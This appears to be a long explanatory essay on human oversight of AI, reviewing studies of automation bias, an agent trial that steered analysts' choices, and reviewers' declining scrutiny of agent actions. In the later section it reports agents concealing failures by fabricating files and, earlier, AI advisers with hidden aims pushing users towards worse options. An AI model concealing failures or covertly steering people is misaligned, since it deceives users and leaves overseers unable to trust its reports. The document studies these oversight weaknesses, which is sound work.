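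Research made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. One of them explained that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Whether that is a good reason depends on how likely the search was to find a problem. Suppose a search finds nothing against a right answer 95 percent of the time. A lawyer's search might find nothing against a wrong answer only 20 percent of the time, but a layperson's might do so 80 percent of the time, because the layperson wouldn't recognise the rule that matters. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, an empty search should raise the lawyer's confidence to

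(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.2) ≈ 0.93,

but the layperson's only to 0.78. A layperson who treats their own search like a lawyer's becomes far too confident.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes, would make this worse, and Recchia and colleagues think it explains their result. People who interpret evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers as they learn more, whatever they believed at the start, so something went wrong. However, the AI gave only 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with misleading web pages could have had a large effect. Every participant also saw the AI's answer before researching the question. Without a group that researched first, the experiment can't separate the mistaken confidence that came from the AI from what people would have picked up from the same pages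 anyway.

The research had some value, because participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. They noticed some signs of the errors, but these were too weak to outweigh what seemed to support the answer.

In an earlier experiment, 192 people discussed similar questions with an AI system before answering. Half had only the discussion and were less accurate than the AI alone (69 percent compared with 75). The other half also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, and their accuracy (73 percent) was not clearly different from the AI's. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also report, in the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, that seeing both arguments improved accuracy when the AI was wrong.

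### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues had reported more hopeful results in an influential 2022 study. People who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. The researchers thought that participants' strategies, such as cross-examining the model, had contributed to this.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation, that people may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. On exam-style questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who ended up with a wrong one (5.6), and accuracy was highest among people who sent none. One might expect the opposite if cross-examination had exposed the model's errors. The pattern doesn't prove their explanation,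 since people also ask more about questions they find hard. But the pattern was absent from a second task, about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, where they could seldom have known the answer themselves.

A reviewer who answers the questions they know and accepts the AI's answers to the rest can improve on the AI's accuracy without any ability to judge its answers. Suppose the reviewer knows the answers to 30 percent of questions, spread evenly over those the AI gets right and wrong, and the AI is right 60 percent of the time. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72 percent, and the reviewer catches 30 percent of the AI's errors.

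Now suppose a better AI is right 95 percent of the time. It no longer makes mistakes on things most people know, so the reviewer knows the answer to only 2 percent of the questions it gets wrong. Together they score 95.1 percent, 23 points higher than before, but the reviewer adds only a tenth of a point to the AI's own score and misses 49 of every 50 errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that this kind of human advantage shrinks as models improve.

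Deferring to the AI on everything else may still be the best policy for someone seeking advice, like the analyst. But a contracts manager who does the same isn't reviewing the clause, so the company is in effect relying on the AI alone.

### Radiologists, with and without experience

Most of the reviewers in these experiments were not experts, but *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images, after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

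| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists put mammograms in the right category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got most of them wrong. A hospital that tested its radiologists only with a reliable AI would conclude that the inexperienced ones were as good at reviewing as the experienced ones.

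The gap between the last two columns combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested radiologists without AI, so the size of each effect is unknown. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60 percent of the time on their own, good suggestions helped them by 20 points and bad ones hurt them by 40. If they would have been right only 40 percent of the time, good suggestions helped by 40 points and bad ones hurt by 20. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI's error rate in the study was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

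Two small studies compared readings made with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers rated brain scans on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. The count for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers it was 19 both with and without the AI, so expertise seems to have protected them in this study.

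Sánchez describes the other study, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with AI. This is the clinical result most like the fall in the catch rate that Shi and colleagues found, although it comes from few readers and from cases chosen to include many errors. This kind of error is also especially easy to overlook because the AI marks nothing that a reader could disagree with, whereas the physicians in the heart-sound experiment had a stated classification to question.

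### Teachers who could see the right mark

Reviewers may miss an AI's error because they don't know enough to recognise it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) largely removed this difficulty in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers already marked correct or incorrect. The teachers also saw a suggested score of 5 out of 10, which some were told came from a colleague and others from an AI system. The score was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2. Each teacher then gave the score they thought the work deserved.

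A teacher who left the suggested score unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark. When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points away on average if it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22 percent of the gap under the human label. When the suggested score was too generous, the average gap was 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance.

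Teachers were somewhat more reluctant to overrule an AI than a colleague, but only when the suggested mark was too strict. It may matter more that their marks stayed far from the fair one whether the suggestion was attributed to an AI or a colleague, even though anyone could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. Some may have disagreed that 8 or 2 was fair, and others may have hurried, since the reward was a donation of half a euro to charity. Sánchez cites a related experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Seeing any suggested answer first may pull a reviewer towards it, and the AI label seems to add relatively little to this effect.

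Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh score made the AI seem more competent and accountable. This is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when its score was harsh, and they gave these ratings after choosing a mark. The experiment also had no correct suggested scores and no group that graded without suggestions, so it cannot show whether suggested scores would help or harm grading overall.

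### When the gain is worth the missed errors

A lower catch rate is a cost, and AI help can be worth that cost. Let g be the number of percentage points by which help improves reviewers' accuracy where the AI is right, and l the number by which it reduces the catch rate. Help raises overall accuracy when

a × g > (1 − a) × l,

which means when a is greater than l / (g + l). For Sonnet's list, the threshold is 16.1 / (7.3 + 16.1), or 69 percent, and Sonnet fell just short at 65.3. For Gemini's smaller questions it is about 56 percent, and Gemini passed it at 63.4.

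An AI that was right 95 percent of the time would pass both thresholds easily. If Sonnet's list changed reviewers' behaviour by the same amounts, it would add 6.9 points where the AI was right and subtract 0.8 where it was wrong. The list would be worth using unless missing an AI error did about nine times as much damage as wrongly overturning a right answer. But reviewers might defer even more to an AI this reliable, which would make l larger.

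The best evidence that the gains from AI help can outweigh the losses comes from medical screening. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. If radiologists had been missing cancers because they relied on the AI, more cancers should have come to light between screenings. Slightly fewer did, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, and the trial showed that AI support was at least not meaningfully worse on this measure. The radiologists may well have caught fewer of the cancers the AI missed, as the ten British readers did, while finding many more because of its prompts.

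Sánchez suggests that AI helps in screening because it points to a spot on the image, which a doctor can inspect quickly. The trial did not test this explanation, though it fits Fok and Weld's argument about answers that people can verify. Similarly, the contracts manager could quickly check an exception that the AI pointed to in the appendix, but would have a harder time checking a report that there was none.

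Reviewers can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. Telling these radiologists to trust AI less could have made their performance worse. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as if they were independent. The same shadow on a scan can mislead both a radiologist and an AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

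Whether AI help makes reviewers better or worse at catching errors also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about intensive-care patients. With the AI's most accurate predictions, participants were 53 to 67 percent better at telling emergencies from other cases than they were unaided. With its most misleading predictions, they were 96 to 120 percent worse, where 100 percent worse means they could not tell the two apart at all. The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy alone, and its misleading predictions led them to get those wrong too.

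Even a small change in reviewers' judgments can matter when one type of mistake is much more serious than another. Shi and colleagues found that unaided reviewers rejected 89.7 percent of detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot. Reviewers with Sonnet's list rejected 81.2 percent, so the share of unsafe plans approved rose from about 10 to 19 percent. Reviewers with the list also approved more of the safe plans, which saves time and annoyance, but few people would accept nearly twice as many unsafe plans in return.

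To estimate the contracts manager's catch rate, the company would need the lawyer to check a sample of clauses the manager had already approved or changed. If the AI misreads 15 percent of hard clauses, 200 of them would contain about 30 errors. If the manager caught ten, the best estimate would be 33 percent, with a plausible range of about 19 to 51 percent. If the AI misread only 5 percent, the lawyer would have to check 600 hard clauses to get an equally precise estimate.

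## Expert decisions that have no single right answer

The lawyer could count the errors that the contracts manager missed because each clause had a correct reading. Whether to renegotiate a clause has no single right answer, and two competent people who agree on every fact could decide differently. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, so if the analyst follows the AI's recommendation to renegotiate, nobody can score her decision as over-reliance, because neither choice is wrong. A reviewer's catch rate is also meaningless on such a question.

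Experts face many questions that have no single right answer. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter, such as what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Researchers can test that assumption without knowing the right answers.

### Measuring influence instead of error

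Measuring an AI's influence requires checking whether its recommendation changes what people choose, not just how often they agree with it. If 70 in 100 analysts would pick option A on their own, then 70 would agree with an AI that always recommends A, even if all 100 ignored it.

A coin flip solves this problem. For each person, the researchers randomly decide whether the AI will favour A or B. If everyone ignores it, 70 percent agree with it when it favours A and 30 percent when it favours B, for an average of 50 percent. The average would be 50 percent whatever the analysts preferred, so anything above that is influence. The size of the influence is

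(share choosing A when the AI favours A) − (share choosing A when the AI favours B).

This is zero if the AI's preference makes no difference and 100 percentage points if everyone follows it.

Advice could also be judged by whether it fits the person's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) built three AI advisers from each participant's value profile. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants compared the three on eight everyday dilemmas and chose which they would rather ask. This approach suits personal dilemmas better than professional ones, where the values that count are often a client's.

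### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial that measured influence in this way. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme or treatment changes, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The practitioners worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about an hour.

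About 40 percent of the cooperative's members had signed up for the service. According to 新智元's Chinese press report *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4 percent and drop it otherwise, but had not defined productivity. Each analyst had to make four analytical choices and then a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options.

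| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare enrolled farms with others, adjusting for differences | Compare how the two groups changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | By production |
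| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

Both options in each row are defensible, but they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the advisers persuade farmers to buy more fertiliser, and yield per hectare rises by 6 percent while costs rise by 5 percent. The increase in yield per hectare meets the board's threshold, but yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1 percent, which does not.

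A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. According to the German news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

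On the four analytical choices, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time. The share choosing a given option was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (p < 0.001). If no analyst chose an option because the agent argued against it, then in about 72 of every 100 decisions the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent favoured. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice regardless of the agent's advice, and half of those choices matched the advice, bringing the total to 86.

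When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed (p < 0.001). This estimate probably rests on few decisions. The 50 analysts made four choices each, and the agent stated its view first on 77 percent of those 200 choices, which leaves about 46 in which the analyst could have spoken first.

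The agent's preference had a smaller and uncertain effect on the final recommendation (17 points, p = 0.069), and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one about twice that size. The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, but that result is uncertain too (23 points, p = 0.110).

The agent's influence on the analysts' earlier choices carried over to their recommendation. By then they had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, and the agent had already influenced how they produced it. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue from the agent's assigned preferences on the four earlier choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the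 analysis was unplanned and covered at most 50 recommendations. But each choice could move the estimate by several points, which could carry it across a threshold of only 3 to 4 percent.

KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the analysis that makes their results look best, and registering late weakens that protection. The delay hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which almost any sensible analysis would have found. It would matter more if the effect on the recommendation had been only just significant, but it was not.

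The participants' expertise is less clear. 新智元 reports that 65 percent had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and that all had passed a test of causal inference. But nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and farming was new to them. An agronomist might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity.

### What the analysts said about their choices

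After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as the others were.

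Leaving out the agent was not necessarily dishonest. If a colleague points out that yield per hectare ignores costs, an analyst who is convinced will naturally give that argument as her reason and may not think to say where she heard it. But an employer cannot tell from her explanation how much the agent contributed. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI may miss much of its influence.

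### The analysts who worked without the agent

The agent also seems to have helped considerably. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 percent of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

Six of the 11 analysts who worked without the agent (55 percent) had serious flaws in their work, but with so few people the plausible range is roughly 28 to 79 percent. Three of the 50 who used the agent had serious flaws, with a plausible range of about 2 to 16 percent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The main weakness is that this part of the trial was not randomised. 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI. They may have differed from the others in skill, patience or familiarity with the software,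 which could have affected both their speed and their error rate. Anthropic sells the agent, which is another reason to want this comparison repeated with random assignment.

If even half of the difference is real, the cooperative would probably do better to hire an analyst who used the agent. A serious flaw is worse than a nudge from one defensible choice to another, because it can make the result wrong.

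A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), had less encouraging results. Twenty professionals used an AI agent on a data-science hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often resisted delegating, breaking the task into parts and scrutinising the agent's output even though they then finished less of the test.

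In the Anthropic trial, by contrast, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The two results may be compatible, because expertise helps people recognise invalid work, but experts will find nothing invalid in a defensible choice. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for mistakes won't detect this kind of influence.

### Persuaded, or going along

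Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they merely went along with it. The analysts had some reason to be persuaded, since the agent made an honest case and both options had real merits. People with no initial view could reasonably adopt the option they had heard a good argument for.

The analysts usually heard the case for only one option. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other, and on 39 percent of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The coin flip determined which option the agent favored, so its preference didn't indicate which one suited the cooperative better. An analyst who had heard the best case for both might have chosen either.

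Repeating the agent's arguments afterwards is consistent with both explanations. Someone who accepted a suggestion without much thought and then had to justify it would probably use the reasons on the screen. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the agent state a preference without giving reasons. If analysts still followed it 86 percent of the time, persuasion could not explain much. In Jones and colleagues' experiment on questions with right answers, one-line messages swayed far fewer people than full conversations did, which suggests that argument accounts for much of the effect.

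The trial also does not show that the agent was more influential than a person would have been, because it compared agents arguing for opposite sides and did not test a colleague making the same arguments. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal they hear. Anyone who speaks first in a meeting can benefit from it.

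### Whether the trust was misplaced

An analyst who expected sound advice on how to weight farms, and got it, did not misplace her trust. If the two options were equally good for the cooperative, she lost nothing by taking the agent's, and her regret, in Biswas's sense, was zero.

Even when two options are both defensible, one may be better for a particular client. A cooperative whose members are short of land may care most about yield per hectare, while one whose members are in debt may care more about costs. The board had left the question open, so the analyst would have served it best by asking or by reporting both figures. If she treated the agent's argument as settling the matter, her trust was misplaced even though her choice was defensible, because the agent had no access to the information about the cooperative's priorities that would have settled it.

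The board may also be trusting the analyst too much. It hired her partly for her independent judgement, and may take her signature to mean that she weighed the alternatives. Turner argues that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. In Turner's view, an analyst should be able to explain why her choices suit the question and how different choices would change the conclusions.

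The habit of going along with advice is also unsafe when the adviser is untrustworthy. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an option that the researchers had designed to be worse, such as a product that did not exist or one that locked buyers into a subscription. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. More than three-quarters of participants still called them helpful.

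Here the researchers could count the shift as harm because they knew which options were worse. The participants did not know this, just as the analysts did not know about the coin flips. Someone who follows an adviser they find helpful may be choosing between two good options or choosing a bad one, and the adviser's apparent helpfulness is weak evidence of which.

### Agreement from a shared model

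In the trial, coin flips determined which options the agent favoured for each analyst. Ordinary agents also have preferences, but they tend to favour the same options for everyone. Without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, KIberblick reports.

Suppose the cooperative's board hires five analysts who don't know one another, and asks each of them whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost. If each were equally likely to choose either, all five would agree only about 6 percent of the time, so the board would have good reason to take notice if they did. Now suppose all five use the same agent, it always favours yield per hectare, and each of them follows it 86 percent of the time. The chance that all five choose yield per hectare is

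0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.47.

The board would then get a unanimous answer almost half the time, even though five people without the agent would usually have been divided. It might conclude that the question had an obvious answer, when the five responses mostly reflected a single opinion. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could produce this kind of false consensus and weaken the independence of safety reviews of AI itself.

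A shared preference also limits how much repeating an analysis can reduce error. Suppose each team's estimate of the productivity gain is typically off by 2 percentage points. If the teams' errors are independent, the average of ten estimates is typically off by only about 0.6 points, because high and low errors partly cancel. If half of the variance in each team's error instead comes from choices made by an agent they all use, the average is typically off by about 1.5 points. Adding a hundred more teams would barely help, because averaging does not reduce the error they share.

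However, some of the disagreement that a shared model removes may not be worth keeping. When many research teams analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy, their prior beliefs were a major reason their results differed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that two AI agents' average results did not detectably change when their instructions included an anti-immigration belief. For one agent, the estimated effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents changed some analytical choices, but not in the pattern found among researchers who held that belief.

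If this result holds more widely, analysts' politics might affect their findings less when they use such agents. The result does not show that the agents' usual choices are neutral. When human teams disagree, readers at least learn that the answer depends on how the analysis is done. They would not learn this if ten teams used the same agent and all reported nearly the same number, as they might.

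### Counting the same evidence twice

People can make a similar mistake with a single AI. *Human AI Collaboration Can Backfire, MIT Finds* (Nour ITS, November 2026) reported that MIT researchers had found that working with AI can make decisions worse when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. A stronger AI can aggravate the problem when it sees the same evidence they do. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists made much the same mistake when they treated an AI's prediction and their own information as independent.

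A made-up example shows the size of the error. The analyst at first thinks the supplier is equally likely to accept or refuse a lower price. Then she reads its recent emails, which are of a kind four times as likely to come from a supplier that would accept as from one that would refuse. Her odds of acceptance go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80 percent. She gives the same emails to the AI, which also puts the chance at 80 percent.

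The AI read only the emails, so if she had already understood them correctly, its agreement gives her no new evidence about the supplier, and the chance is still 80 percent. If the AI had reached its figure from separate evidence, such as the supplier's published accounts, she could multiply the odds to get 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. If she believes 94 percent without that evidence, she expects about 6 refusals in 100 cases like this one, when there would be 20.

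The same example shows how a stronger AI could lead to a worse decision. Suppose the company will open negotiations only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. A weaker AI that missed some of the hints in the emails might put the chance at 67 percent, or odds of 2:1. The analyst would wrongly combine this with her own view to get 8:1, or 89 percent, and the company would rightly hold back. With the stronger AI, she would get 94 percent and the company would go ahead. She would have done better to adopt the AI's 80 percent than to combine it with her own.

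In practice the overlap is rarely complete. A stronger AI may notice something in the emails that she overlooked, and then its opinion is partly new evidence. She can't easily tell how much is new, especially if she heard the AI's view before forming her own, as the analysts in the Anthropic trial did on most decisions. If she got her opinion from the AI and later takes its agreement as confirmation, she counts the AI's opinion twice.

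## How human oversight weakens in everyday use

Most of the reviewers in the experiments so far worked for an hour or two on tasks that researchers had chosen. The contracts manager has to review the AI's clauses every week, alongside other work. Over months, several pressures could weaken that review: too much to read, errors so rare that looking for them becomes dull, fading skill, unclear responsibility and short deadlines. The evidence on these pressures is uneven. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most writing on oversight is either theory or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks.

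Mitchell and colleagues make the broadest case that these pressures are serious, concluding that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews other people's research but reports no experiment of its own. It concerns AI agents, systems that carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also approving steps, judging results and foreseeing harm. The agent also produces reasoning, plans and records of its tool use faster than anyone can follow. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and output, and treat the overseer's needs as a separate matter.

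Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is less prepared to take over when the machine fails.

The studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite support parts of this argument. In one, experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to tell them what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another found that agents sometimes concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, so a person who reads only an agent's own report can miss those failures. But some of the evidence for the central claim, that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it, is indirect, including developers' own accounts of losing concentration and an essay-writing study that found reduced brain connectivity in people using language models. A direct test would follow the same reviewers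 for months and measure how many errors they catch.

### More output than anyone can read

One short instruction can set off a lot of work, which increases the amount to review. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. A typical session had about four instructions, or roughly 9,600 words of output. Reading this at 240 words a minute takes 40 minutes, and checking it takes longer.

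Users who seemed expert at the task got about 3,200 words per instruction, compared with 600 for novices. The people best able to judge the output therefore had the most to check, although they may also have known which parts they could skip.

Suppose the contracts manager has ten hours a week for reviews and needs half an hour to read a clause properly, which is enough time for 20 clauses. If the analyst's department sends 60, the manager has to choose which third to read. A manager who catches 60 percent of the errors in the clauses they read will catch, on average, 20 percent of all the errors if they choose at random, and 40 percent if they can choose a third that contains two-thirds of the errors. More volume therefore does less damage when a reviewer knows where errors are likely, but this is hard to know on opaque problems.

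Reading all of an agent's finished work is not enough to oversee the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) distinguishes the code an agent writes from the actions it takes while writing it. The effects of those actions may never appear in the code. For example, an agent might delete a file or send data outside the company, and someone who reviewed only the code would not find out.

Usage data also show less human involvement in more complex tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined actions by agents that its business customers and outside developers had built. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, though customers may have had further checks that Anthropic could not see. The data document the volume of work well, but they do not measure how many more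 errors people miss because of it.

### When almost every answer is fine

As an AI becomes more reliable, reviewers have fewer errors to find. Suppose the manager reads 50 clauses a week. If the AI misreads 15 percent of them, it makes seven or eight errors a week. If it misreads 1 percent, it makes one every two weeks. A manager who catches a third of the errors will then find one every six weeks, after reading about 300 clauses. It is hard to keep looking carefully for something that turns up so rarely. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that some banks have begun to worry about this, but their concern does not show how much reviewers' attention declines.

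In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because if 99 in 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent.

A more informative test had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in the session refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

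The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the idea that repetition dulls attention, but people who reach 50 requests may also be the ones who click through quickly and were less careful from the start. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Even so, people missed six out of seven commands that were meant to be obvious, and most errors in a contract clause are much less obvious.

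The same article shows that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. Part of the difference must be that users can dislike a plan even if it isn't dangerous. But plans also come up less often and concern what the user wants, which most users can judge. People may pay more attention when a request is infrequent and they have an opinion about it.

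### How approval habits change over months

Experience changes how people supervise agents. In Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

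The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled with experience, but experienced users still let 91 percent of turns pass. Many interruptions had nothing to do with catching errors. About 32 percent supplied technical context or a correction, while 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Whether people stepped in at the right moments is unknown. People who disliked giving an agent freedom may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

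Manual approval is a weak safeguard if users refuse only one dangerous command in seven, so giving it up may do little harm. Users may even supervise the agent better if they spend the time watching its overall progress. Within Anthropic, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used code review records to follow 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. They carried out 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The table orders these reviews by how many reviews of agent code the person had already done, and compares the first tenth with the last tenth.

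| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise in approvals is smaller, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, between the earlier and later halves of each person's own reviews. Just over half the reviewers became more approving, and 28 percent became less so. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of data from the same collection, suggests that the shift may be too small to appear in simple statistics about the words reviewers use.

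Yu and colleagues think approval of agents' code rose because reviewers grew used to approving it and inspected it less. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general, because approval of code written by people fell over the same months. Easier submissions probably do not explain the rise either, because the agents' submissions stayed about the same size.

However, improvements in the agents could also explain these results. All four agents in the main comparison were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. They treat the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection, but careful reviewers would also comment less on better code. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue grew, but it does not measure how long anyone spent reading. To separate habit from justified trust,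 researchers would need to know how many defects the reviewers let through.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how careless approvals could make the problem worse. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users respond. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve. This feedback loop is plausible, but the paper presents it only as a possibility and does not measure it.

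They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. This difference makes adapting harder, but not impossible. The rise in interruptions suggests that some users are already trying.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill

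A reviewer who seldom does a task alone may get worse at it, and then be less able to tell when the AI has done it badly. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes an MIT Media Lab test of this. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their accompanying images were real. They were 21 percent more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of the participants felt they were improving even as their performance declined.

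MIT News mentions no comparison group that judged news for a month without AI. Accuracy could therefore have fallen because the items in the fourth week were harder or people had grown bored, rather than because of the chatbot. The study used only about 50 validated news items, so a few difficult ones could have affected the result. It also tested people's unaided judgement, not whether they had become worse at catching the chatbot's mistakes. For someone who always has an accurate chatbot available, the gain from using it may outweigh the loss in unaided accuracy.

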